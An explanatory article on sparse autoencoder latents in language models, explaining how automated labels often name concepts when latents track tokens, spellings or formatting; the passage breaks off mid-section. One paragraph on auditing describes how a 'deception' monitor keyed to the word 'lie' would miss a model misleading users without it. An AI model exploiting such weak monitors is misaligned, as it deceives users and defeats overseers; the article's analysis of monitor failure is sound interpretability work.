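# When a token-level feature is labelled as a concept: how AI-written labels overstate abstraction

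## What is a latent, and how does it get a label?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to split that activity into many separate units called latents. Each latent is active on only a small fraction of text. Someone who wants to know what a model is representing at a given word can look up which latents are active there, if someone has worked out what each latent stands for. Large SAEs have millions of latents, too many for people to study one by one, so a second language model reads some of the text on which each latent is active and writes a short label, such as "legal terms and court case references". These labels sometimes overstate how abstract a latent is, naming an idea when the latent follows a particular word, spelling or piece of formatting.

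### Tokens and activations

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. A token is often a whole word, but often only a piece of one. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a prompt in which "disappearing" is a single token, while "reappearing", next to it, is split into "re", "app" and "earing". Most tokenizers also treat "Color", "color" and "color" with a space in front as three different tokens, though a human reader hardly notices the difference.

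The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. These vectors are the model's activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies small open models, including Pythia-70M, whose vectors each have 512 numbers. In the first layers, the vector mostly reflects which token it belongs to. Later layers mix in information from the preceding tokens, so the vector at "blue" in an election report can differ from the vector at "blue" in a weather forecast.

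Individual neurons in a model are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper explains this with the superposition hypothesis, which is that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a combination of many neurons. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

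### How an SAE encodes and rebuilds an activation

The two halves of an SAE are an encoder and a decoder. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, who trained SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 models, write them as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x}(f) = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

In the first formula, $x$ is the activation vector at one token and has $n$ numbers. $W_{enc}$ is a table of learned weights with one row for each of the $M$ latents, and $M$ is much larger than $n$. Multiplying $x$ by a row gives a single number, roughly how far $x$ points in the direction that row's latent detects. The learned offsets $b_{enc}$ shift those numbers up or down, and the function $\sigma$ then sets most of them to zero. The result, $f(x)$, is a list of $M$ non-negative numbers, one for each latent's activation at that token.

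SAEs use different functions for $\sigma$. The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each latent. If the threshold is 0.5, a value of 0.4 becomes zero and a value of 3.2 stays 3.2. Earlier SAEs used ReLU, which sets only negative values to zero. Another design, TopK, keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero.

The second formula runs the other way. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in the model's activation space, one per latent, and $b_{dec}$ is a learned offset. If only latents 17 and 4,002 are active, with strengths 3.2 and 1.1, then the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is the offset plus 3.2 times direction 17 plus 1.1 times direction 4,002. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small:

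$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared error between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second counts the active latents, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one relative to the error. Neither term measures meaning. Training keeps a direction if it helps rebuild activations from few parts, and a direction for one frequent token may help as much as a direction for an idea.

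Many papers call these units features. McDougall and colleagues prefer "latents", to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the conceptual features that researchers suppose the language model contains. Researchers still have to check whether a given latent matches one of those features.

Large SAEs have too many latents for people to label by hand. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained one with about 34 million on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In that larger SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token on average, and roughly 65% were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

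### How a label comes about

Automatic labelling started with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write and score explanations of what neurons do, and OpenAI released the results for every neuron in GPT-2. Researchers soon applied the method to SAEs. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used open version, whose steps are typical.

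To label latents, Paulo and colleagues first ran the language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens, mostly in stretches of 256, and recorded where each latent was active and how strongly. Some latents yield too few examples. In an SAE with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% per layer were never active in the sample, and 30% were active no more than 200 times.

The pipeline picks a small set of excerpts for each latent from these records. The simplest method is to take the excerpts on which the latent is most active. Neuronpedia, a public website where people browse latents and their labels, offers a version that takes the top 20, each up to 32 tokens long. Paulo and colleagues used 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, drawn from across the range of activation strengths to include weaker activations.

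The pipeline then marks the active tokens. Paulo and colleagues put double angle brackets around them in the text and list their strengths underneath. In one demonstration excerpt, the brackets surround "over the moon", and the three words have strengths of 5, 6 and 9. The Neuronpedia version brackets only tokens that exceed 60% of the latent's maximum, so a token with moderate activation looks the same as one with none. Bills and colleagues listed one token per line, each with a number from 0 to 10.

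The explainer, the language model that writes the label, receives the marked excerpts, an instruction to describe briefly what the marked parts have in common, and a few worked examples to imitate. In the prompt from Bills and colleagues, one worked example has high values on "earing" (from "reappearing") and "aping" (from "escaping"), and the answer supplied is "present tense verbs ending in 'ing'". Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the explainer and put the cost at about $200 per million latents. In this standard setup, the explainer is not given the SAE's weights or any text on which the latent is inactive, so it has to base the label on a few dozen short excerpts and whatever it learned about language in training.

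### How researchers score a label

A label is a guess, so the last step is to check it. Another language model, the scorer, tries to use the label to predict the latent's behavior on text that the explainer did not use. Three versions of this check are common.

In simulation, the scorer predicts how active the latent should be on each token if the label is right. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Cunningham and colleagues published these scores for the first five latents in one of their SAEs, with labels written by GPT-4. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and a label about the number 5 scored 0.57. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than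 no prediction. Five latents are too few to conclude much from, but their labels range from single characters to fields of human activity.

In detection, the scorer reads whole excerpts, some that activate the latent and some that do not, and decides whether each one fits the label. The example in the prompt uses a label about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". An excerpt about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski matches, and one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* does not. The scorer does not have to make token-by-token predictions or identify which word activated the latent.

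Fuzzing returns to individual tokens. Some tokens in each excerpt are marked, sometimes the active ones and sometimes others, and the scorer decides whether the marks are correct. With the same football label, the marks in the Gronkowski excerpt are correct when they surround "tight end". In another excerpt, about offensive line coaches, the marks are on "about" and "men", so they are wrong even though the excerpt is plainly about football.

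Detection and fuzzing are usually scored by accuracy, and guessing would score 0.5 if half the cases were matches. Their main advantage is that they cost less than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with a Llama 70B scorer costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing, against $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that none of the three methods measures how abstract a latent is.

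### The levels at which a label can describe a latent

Suppose an explainer sees ten excerpts, and the marked token in each is "color". Several quite different latents could have produced them. Boggust and colleagues surveyed thousands of latents to build a structured language for labels, and its levels give a convenient scale for comparing these possibilities: an exact string, the forms of a word, a field of meaning, and a restriction to some context.

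| Level | Active on | Silent on | A label that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | "a splash of color" | "many colors" | the string "color" |
| Forms of a word | "many colors", "coloring book" | "blue jeans" | "color" and its word forms |
| Field of meaning | "blue jeans", "a red rose" | "old jeans" | names of colors |
| Token in a given context | "a blue state", in an election report | "blue skies" | "blue" in political text |

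A token-level latent responds to an exact string or the forms of one word, so a short list of spellings predicts when it is active, whatever the text means. A concept-level latent responds to a meaning across different wordings. The Golden Gate Bridge latent that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet is a good candidate, since it is also active on pictures of the bridge, which need not contain the words. A token-in-context latent is active only when the right token appears in the right surroundings. Cunningham and colleagues found several that are active on apostrophes, including one for contractions such as "I'll" and "they'll" and another for "don't" and "won't".

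The boundary between token-level and concept-level latents is not sharp. A dozen tokens cover most mentions of color in English, so activity on "red" and "blue" is about equally consistent with a latent that responds to a list of words and one that responds to the concept of color. Activity on "the shade of a ripe lemon" would be evidence for the concept.

It is fine for a latent to be low on this scale. Language models have to handle spelling, grammar and punctuation, so an SAE that reconstructs their activations faithfully should contain latents for these. One of the apostrophe latents is an example, and "apostrophes" is a good label for it. When Cunningham and colleagues removed it from the model's activations, the prediction of "s" as the next token fell most, as expected if the latent helps the model write "let's" and possessives.

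A label can mislead when its level of abstraction differs from the latent's. Suppose a latent is active only on the string "color" but is labelled "references to color and visual appearance". A reader will expect it to be active on "blue jeans", but it isn't. They won't expect it to be active on a line of web-page code that sets a color property to a number, since nobody is describing how anything looks, but it is active there because the string occurs. A label can also be too narrow, as when a latent for colors in general is labelled "the word 'color'", but this error at least doesn't credit the model with an abstraction for which there is no evidence.

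### What people do with labels

Bricken and colleagues write that a good decomposition of a model would make it possible, among other things, to monitor the model for the activation of a specific feature and to change its behavior in predictable ways by changing the values of some features. They say both uses require a description of what activates the feature, and that this description has to make sense on a diverse dataset, possibly including artificial examples written to test it. In everyday use, the label takes the place of that description. *Making LLMs Explainable*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how a person can steer Gemma 2 by searching the labels for a concept, inserting the matching SAE into the model, and turning the latent's value up or down while the model writes. These steps don't include looking at the texts on which the latent is active.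 When Google DeepMind (2025) released SAEs for the next generation of Gemma models, it named auditing and debugging AI agents among the hoped-for uses and pointed readers to an interactive demonstration on Neuronpedia.

An audit that relies on a latent's label can be meaningless if the label overstates how abstract the latent is. Templeton and colleagues report latents related to lying and deception, and an auditor might search for "deception", pick the latent with the best-looking label and set an alarm on it. If that latent responds only to the word "lie" and its forms, the alarm will go off at a dictionary entry for "lie" but not when the model misleads a user without using the word. The auditor, having read only the label, would then wrongly conclude that the model was being honest.

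## How many latents follow tokens, spellings or formatting, and why?

Published estimates of the share of latents that depend on particular tokens range from a fraction of a percent to about three quarters, mostly because researchers counted different things. For example, a latent passes a loose test if it is active when the model reads the word "blue" by itself, but to pass a strict test it must also be inactive on almost everything else.

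### Counts on GPT-2 small

The highest estimates come from *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025), which studies RES-JB, a public set of SAEs that Joseph Bloom trained on GPT-2 small. It estimates that 35% to 45% of the latents mostly rebuild the activation of a common single token, and that almost 70% rebuild that of a common pair of tokens. The two groups must overlap, since they total more than 100%.

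In their basic experiment, Dooms and Wilhelm give the model only a start-of-text marker and a single token, so no other text can influence the activation at that token. They run the SAE on this activation to see which latents the token can activate by itself. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gives, for each latent, a list of tokens that are enough to activate it. They also tried the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. They present the 35–45% and 70% figures as empirical estimates and give no exact cut-off for "common" or for how much of an activation a latent has to rebuild, so both figures are rough.

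In layer 8 of the model's 12 layers, they found that 76% of latents were active on at least one token presented alone. They checked how well these single tokens predicted what activates each latent. Among these latents, the prediction matched the latent's top token in 39% of cases and at least one of its tokens in 66%. That is roughly 30% and 50% of all latents in the layer, though the description of this check is brief and other readings are possible.

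As a count of token-level latents, the 76% figure is too high. A latent for colors in general would pass the same test, because "blue" alone indicates a color. The remaining 24% aren't all concept-level latents either, since a latent for the pair "of the", or for "blue" only in political text, could fail to activate on any token in isolation. A minority of latents did not respond to any of the 212,000 short sequences, and Dooms and Wilhelm found their behavior more semantically interesting.

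They also examined the first 21 latents in the layer 8 SAE by hand. Nine follow one token or its close variants, such as "Pier", "told" and "recipe"/"recipes". Four follow a collection of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". Most of the others follow pairs, like the "s" in "20s", or combine tokens with wider context, and they could not explain two. One of the collections consists of "solved", "addressed" and "resolved". The label "resolution of problems" might be right for that latent, but the list doesn't show whether the latent would be active on "the leak has stopped".

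The number of latents that follow tokens also depends on the size of the SAE. Bloom had trained SAEs of several sizes on layer 8, and Dooms and Wilhelm counted how many single tokens strongly activated each latent (above 5). Small SAEs have too few latents to devote any to one token or a few. Latents in medium-sized SAEs cover several tokens each, and those in the largest SAEs tend to respond to specific tokens. Extra latents can evidently represent individual words as easily as finer ideas. These results come from a chart, which shows the trend more clearly than its size.

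### Counts on newer models

GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and has only 124 million parameters. Larger, more recent models may represent more abstract things for an SAE to find, so counts from GPT-2 may not apply to them.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for single-token latents in six models, including GPT-2 small and several Gemma and Llama models. They took the 20 tokens on which a latent is most active and applied three criteria:

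- The highest activation exceeds the second highest by at least 30% of its own value.
- At least 60% of the 20 are the same word, ignoring capitals and leading spaces.
- The top token is a complete word rather than a fragment.

Cho and colleagues report that 364 latents (1.48%) passed in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. Without the complete-word criterion, the GPT-2 count rises to 4,227 (17%). Loosening the other two criteria as well, to 20% and 50%, raises it to 7,171 (29%).

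These percentages are misleading because Cho and colleagues count latents across all 12 layers of GPT-2 but divide by the 24,576 latents in one layer. Dividing by all 294,912 latents gives 0.12% for the strict criteria and 2.4% for the loosest. The Gemma figures are harder to correct because the share reported for the first layer of Gemma-2-2B (0.50%) is higher than the share for the whole model (0.47%), which should be impossible if the same method produced both.

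The 0.12% estimate for token-level latents is probably much too low. If the 20 tokens are occurrences in text, as the second criterion suggests, a latent that is equally active every time "color" appears fails the first criterion, because its top two activations are about the same. Dooms and Wilhelm read 21 latents at layer 8 by hand and found that nine follow one token. Of the 364 latents that meet the strict criteria used by Cho and colleagues, 91% are in the first layer, which leaves about 33 for the other eleven layers combined. Both groups studied the same RES-JB SAEs, so nearly all of the difference comes from their definitions.

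Cho and colleagues also compared these latents with their labels on Neuronpedia. The label contains the top token for 64% of the 364 latents, compared with 8% of other latents. So even for the clearest token-level latents, about a third of labels don't contain the token. Some of those labels may still be fine, for example if they use a different form of the word.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, counted differently, using only the weights of the model and the SAE. They combined each latent's decoder direction with the table the model uses to choose its next token, which gave a score for how strongly the latent promotes each token in the vocabulary. They then tested whether the ten highest-scoring tokens are spelled similarly, whether the model represents those tokens with similar vectors, and whether the latent's effect is concentrated on a few tokens.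 On average across layers, 24% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed all three tests.

The figure of about a quarter depends on Liu and Deng's thresholds. They set each one at the median of a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's latents pass any single test by construction. Latents that promote more than the forms of one word can also pass. One in Gemma-2-9B promotes "your", "Your" and "yours" along with words for "your" in Thai and Korean, and another promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "refrigeration". Either could be a concept-level latent. The tokens a latent promotes may also differ from the ones that activate it. The results are good evidence that many latents in newer models are closely linked to a small cluster of tokens, but they don't show what share are token-level.

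### Measuring how much a latent depends on tokens

A yes-or-no count hides how strongly a latent depends on tokens. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used two continuous measures. Both start by running a latent over a large body of text and adding up its activation separately for each token in the vocabulary. Let $p_t$ be the share of the total that falls on token $t$. Token concentration is the share that falls on the latent's 30 top tokens, which Ma and colleagues rank by mean activation:

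$$C_{30} = \sum_{t \in \text{top 30}} p_t$$

Token entropy measures how widely the activation spreads over tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Suppose 90% of a latent's activation falls on " color", 5% on "Color" and 5% on " colors". The first token contributes $-0.9 \log_2 0.9$, or 0.14 bits, to the entropy, and each of the others contributes $-0.05 \log_2 0.05$, or 0.22 bits, for a total of about 0.57 bits. If a latent spreads its activation equally over 20 tokens, the entropy is $\log_2 20$, or 4.32 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of tokens, about 1.5 in the first case and 20 in the second. Ma and colleagues use normalized entropy, which usually means dividing the entropy by its maximum possible value so the result lies between 0 and 1.

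Low concentration and high entropy might look like signs of abstraction, but some simple hypothetical latents show how unreliable that is.

| Latent active on | Concentration | Entropy | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| " color" (90%), "Color" (5%), " colors" (5%) | 100% | 0.57 bits | Token-level |
| 20 color words, equally | 100% | 4.32 bits | List of words, or a concept |
| " blue", only in political text | 100% | 0 bits | Token-in-context |
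| Whatever token comes early in a sentence | Low | High | Position |

The color-word latent has high entropy even if it is just a list of 20 strings. The political "blue" latent has zero entropy, although it depends on what the text is about. Neither measure counts how often a token appears without activating the latent. If " blue" occurs 1,000 times and the latent is active on 60 of them, the token is necessary but far from sufficient. A token-level latent would be active on nearly all 1,000.

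Ma and colleagues applied the concentration measure to latents that looked as if they might represent reasoning. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents whose activation differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary text. The models were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. Between 30% and 78% of the candidates in each combination had more than half of their activation on 30 tokens. Many also became active when Ma and colleagues inserted a few of those tokens into unrelated text. A researcher would be inclined to label these candidates "reasoning", but the percentages can't be generalized to all latents, because the selection favors latents that respond to words common in reasoning.

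The choice of text also matters. At layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B, 32 of the 100 candidates from mathematics problems exceeded the 50% mark, compared with 63 of the 100 from general questions. The two lists contain different latents, so the gap reflects both the latents selected and the text on which Ma and colleagues measured them.

### Early, middle and late layers

Ma and colleagues measured every layer of Gemma-3-4B, again on mathematics problems, and found lower token concentration and higher entropy in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. They report similar trends in other models. Liu and Deng's pass rates in the two Gemma-2 models follow a matching pattern, with high rates in the early layers, lower rates in the middle and high rates again in the late layers. Moving the thresholds between the 25th and 75th percentiles barely changes the ranking of layers.

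Early and late latents are close to tokens for different reasons. The difference is easiest to see in Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate tables of token vectors for reading and predicting tokens, whereas Gemma-2 uses one table for both. Liu and Deng compared each latent with both Llama tables. Latents in the first layers align with the tokens that the model reads, but this alignment is negligible after the first third of the model. The share of latents that align with the tokens the model predicts starts near zero and rises to over 50% in the last layer.

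So a late latent may be tied to a single token that does not appear in the text that activates it. For instance, a latent that promotes "York" may be active on "New". An explainer that works from activating excerpts is shown "New" and has to guess that the latent promotes "York".

### Latents for spelling

Some latents respond to how a token is spelled. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents in Gemma-2-2B that represent a word's first letter. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, then searched for the latent whose direction was closest to the probe's. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations directly. In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 appears to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines how often its activations are correct with what share of S-words it catches, is 0.81 out of 1.

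Latent 6510 does not activate on "short", though the probe detects that the word starts with S and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, activates instead. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the latent for a specific word has absorbed part of the general latent's function. Latent 1085 contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510, but its activation on "short" is about five times latent 6510's normal activation, so it contributes a similar amount of information about the letter. Removing latent 1085 made the model much worse at naming the first letter of "short". When Chanin and colleagues first took the S component out of the latent, removing the rest had no significant effect.

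Absorption happens because it reduces the number of active latents. "Short" starts with S, so an SAE with separate latents for the word and the letter needs both whenever "short" appears. If the "short" latent also includes the S direction, it can represent both with no loss of accuracy. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which a general feature was present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. Separate latents would average 0.30 active latents per input, and absorption reduces that to 0.25. The SAE learned the absorbed version, but it recovered each feature perfectly when the two occurred independently.

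Absorption affects labels in two ways. "Words starting with S" reasonably describes most of latent 6510's behavior, but nobody could predict the exceptions from the label. And a label for latent 1085 would probably mention the word "short" and omit the spelling information. Wider SAEs and those that allow fewer active latents have more absorption. Chanin and colleagues found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Their measure only counts cases where the general latent doesn't activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates, so the true rates are probably higher.

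Spelling latents can also be narrower than they look. An SAE at layer 0 has one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L", so the label "words starting with L" would be too broad for either.

### Latents for position and formatting

Some latents depend on where a token is in the text. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents in Gemma-2-2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. For each latent, they compared the strength of its direction in the model's activations with the token's distance from the last period, the last line break and the start of the input. Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10, and those that track position in the whole input occur throughout the model. Adding extra line breaks did not affect the paragraph latents,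 which suggests that they follow paragraph boundaries rather than the line-break character.

The early layers also have latents that separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words like "the" and "in". Some latents in the last layers correspond to the first letter of the next token. At layer 25, Sun and colleagues found 114 latents that each promote or suppress a set of tokens, at least 90% of which begin with the same character. One of them, for the letter R, is active on 16% of all tokens. Those tokens may have nothing visible in common, because the R belongs to a word the model has not yet written. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the frequently active latents, so there may be other kinds.

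Formatting latents are often very specific. One of the SAEs that Dooms and Wilhelm trained on GPT-2 small has a latent for the colon in a time of day, another for a comma inside parentheses, and another for text ending in a number in brackets.

### Short sequences dominate the training data

Dooms and Wilhelm attribute the large number of token latents to the text used to train SAEs. In OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, many short sequences of tokens occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence. An SAE is trained to minimize its total error over this text, and reconstructing "of the" accurately reduces that error much more than reconstructing a rare combination of ideas. Consistent with this explanation, the error on a single token falls as its frequency rises in layers 5, 8 and 11 of GPT-2 small.

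Frequency would matter less if context greatly changed a token's activation. Dooms and Wilhelm cut the context down to the last few tokens and compared the resulting activation with the original. In GPT-2 small, three tokens were generally enough to closely approximate the original. They also compared the activation at the end of a prompt with the activations of all tokens in isolation. The nearest match was the prompt's own last token or a near-identical one more than 20% of the time, even in Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. This doesn't show that context is unimportant, because two activations can be close overall and still differ in a small component that strongly affects the model's behavior.

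Even a transformer with random weights gives each token a characteristic activation, so latents can follow tokens without the model having learned anything. This may be part of why Heap and colleagues found that label scores fail to distinguish trained transformers from random ones.

To test their explanation, Dooms and Wilhelm added a lookup table to the SAE, with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary:

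$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} + W_{lookup}(t)$$

Here $t$ is the current token, and the other symbols are those of the ordinary decoder. Each vector in the table starts from the activation of its token in isolation, and training then adjusts it. The encoder stays the same, but the latents now only need to account for the difference between the activation and the token's entry in the table. A latent that only rebuilds the average activation of "the" no longer reduces the error, because the table already supplies that average.

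In these "tokenized" SAEs, fewer than 5% of latents were active on any single token in isolation, compared with 76% for RES-JB at layer 8, though the two counts may use different activation thresholds. The tokenized SAEs matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents, and on GPT-2 small they reached the ordinary SAEs' final accuracy 6 to 10 times faster. The table also helped on a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, although Dooms and Wilhelm only had the resources for short training runs there. At layer 12, replacing the model's activations with the tokenized SAE's reconstructions increased the prediction error by 4.5%, compared with 7.6% for an SAE without the table.

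Dooms and Wilhelm then rated 20 latents from each of several SAEs, without knowing which SAE they came from, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The average for TopK SAEs was 1.7 without the table and 3.0 with it. They call this preliminary, and 20 latents is a small sample. Still, the results suggest that most of the single-token latents were not capturing anything subtle, since a table with no access to context could replace them. Several of the first 25 latents in one tokenized SAE are still for short sequences, such as "shown that" and "found that", and Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to longer sequences.

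### Sparsity favors what stays the same

Ma and colleagues give another reason, one that would apply even if every sequence were equally common. Suppose that a model's activation during step-by-step reasoning has two parts. One is a fixed cue, such as the direction for the token "wait", which often appears in such text. The other part varies with how the reasoning is worded and divided into steps. They write the activation as

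$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of the cue and $a$ is its strength. The vector $g$ is random and spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1, and $b$ is the strength of this varied part. The SAE has exactly one latent for each of the $k$ directions, and chooses activations $z$ that minimize

$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

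The columns of $W$ are the $k$ directions. The penalty here is the sum of the sizes of the latents' activations, rather than the number of active latents.

Because the directions are at right angles, we can solve for each latent separately. If the activation has a component $x$ along a latent's direction, the best value $z$ for that latent minimizes $(x-z)^2 + \lambda|z|$. When $x$ is greater than $\lambda/2$, setting the derivative to zero gives $z = x - \lambda/2$. So the penalty reduces the size of each component by $\lambda/2$ and sets any component smaller than that to zero.

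Take $a = b = 1$, so that the two parts are equally strong, and $\lambda = 0.4$, so that every component loses 0.2. The cue is a single component of size 1 and keeps 0.8. If the varied part covers 25 dimensions, a typical component has size $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$, and only about a third of them survive at all. With 100 dimensions the typical size is 0.1, and about 5% survive. The theorem puts an upper limit on the recovered energy of the varied part, meaning the average sum of the squares of its latents' activations:

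$$b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. For 25 dimensions, $u = 1$ and the limit is 0.48. For 100 dimensions, $u = 2$ and the limit is 0.05. The actual values are lower still, about 0.15 and 0.01 by the exact formula in the proof. The cue retains an energy of $0.8^2 = 0.64$ in both cases. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs: if the number of active latents stays fixed, the share of the varied part that they can recover shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows.

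The theorem's setting is highly idealized. It assumes the SAE already has the right directions, so it leaves out how training finds them. Real SAEs have many more latents than dimensions, and their directions overlap. The theorem also assumes the cue has the same strength every time. Ma and colleagues describe the theorem as motivation for their experiments.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that the varied part has no preferred direction. If a model had a direction for reasoning that stayed the same across wordings, it would be as stable as the direction for "wait", and by the same argument an SAE would keep it. So the theorem shows that sparsity favors whatever is constant across examples, which could be a token or a meaning. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is active on both the name and pictures of the bridge, which suggests that at least some meanings are constant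 enough for an SAE to keep.

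## Why does an explainer name a concept when the latent follows a token?

An explainer usually works from a few short excerpts that strongly activate a latent, and these often share a topic. If the marked token is the same in every excerpt, a label naming the token and one naming the topic both fit. Excerpts that would distinguish between the labels, such as ones with the same token in text on another topic, are usually missing.

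### An invented latent for "bank"

Suppose a latent is active on "bank" in every sense, from river banks to blood banks, but the ten excerpts at the top of its list are all about finance. At least three descriptions fit them, and they make different predictions about other text:

| Text | "bank" in any sense | "bank" in financial text | Financial institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bank raised its rates" | Active | Active | Active |
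| "The river bank flooded" | Active | Silent | Silent |
| "The credit union raised its rates" | Silent | Silent | Active |

All ten excerpts resemble the sentence about the bank's rates, where the three descriptions agree. The explainer can rule out some broader labels because the excerpts also contain unmarked tokens. If "loan" and "mortgage" are unmarked, the latent doesn't respond to financial vocabulary in general. But the explainer can't rule out "financial institutions" unless an excerpt contains an unmarked mention of a credit union or another lender.

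A top ten can easily be this uniform. Suppose "bank" occurs 1,000 times in the text sample, 800 times in financial text and 200 times elsewhere, and the latent is active every time. Its activation averages 10 in financial text and 8 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. If activations are normally distributed in each group, the ten strongest are those above about 12.2. A non-financial use would have to be more than four standard deviations above its average to reach the top ten, and the chance that any of the 200 does so is about 0.2%. Ten excerpts picked at random from the 1,000 would include at least one non-financial use 89% of the time.

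The ten strongest excerpts would all be financial whether the latent is for "bank" in any sense or for financial institutions, so their lack of variety doesn't favor either label. But an explainer that overlooks how they were selected may treat these excerpts as a random sample, which would favor the financial label. In a random sample, a latent for "bank" in any sense would produce ten financial excerpts only 11% of the time, while a latent for financial institutions would always produce them, so ten financial excerpts would favor the financial label by about nine to one.

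### Patterns that change with the dataset

People made this mistake before language models wrote labels. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT, an early language model from Google. They then read the sentences that most strongly activated each neuron they studied.

The top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer depended on the dataset. In questions from Quora, they asked about the meaning of a song. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date, such as "On 16 June 2006". In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who looked at only one of these datasets would have a clear and probably wrong idea of what the neuron represents.

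Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators didn't know whether a set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the model's activation space, or sentences picked at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. We have no reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept, so a clear pattern in the top ten sentences is weak evidence that a neuron represents one. Neurons also averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

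"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" gives two main reasons, along with annotator error, why a direction in activation space can falsely appear to encode a single concept. BERT represents similar sentences with similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the activation space, distinct enough that a simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its vector. The paper recommends testing any interpretation on several datasets.

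SAE latents should be more consistent than BERT neurons, since researchers train SAEs to separate what neurons mix together. A diverse dataset also helps but doesn't remove the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a particular next token, using the Pile, which combines many smaller text datasets. It notes that a neuron's top excerpts could still all come from one of these datasets if the neuron reaches its maximum only in one kind of text. The "bank" latent's highest activations, for example, are all in financial text.

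### Testing GPT-4's labels

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the labels that OpenAI's researchers generated with GPT-4 for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The test covered 300 neurons chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% by OpenAI's own measure.

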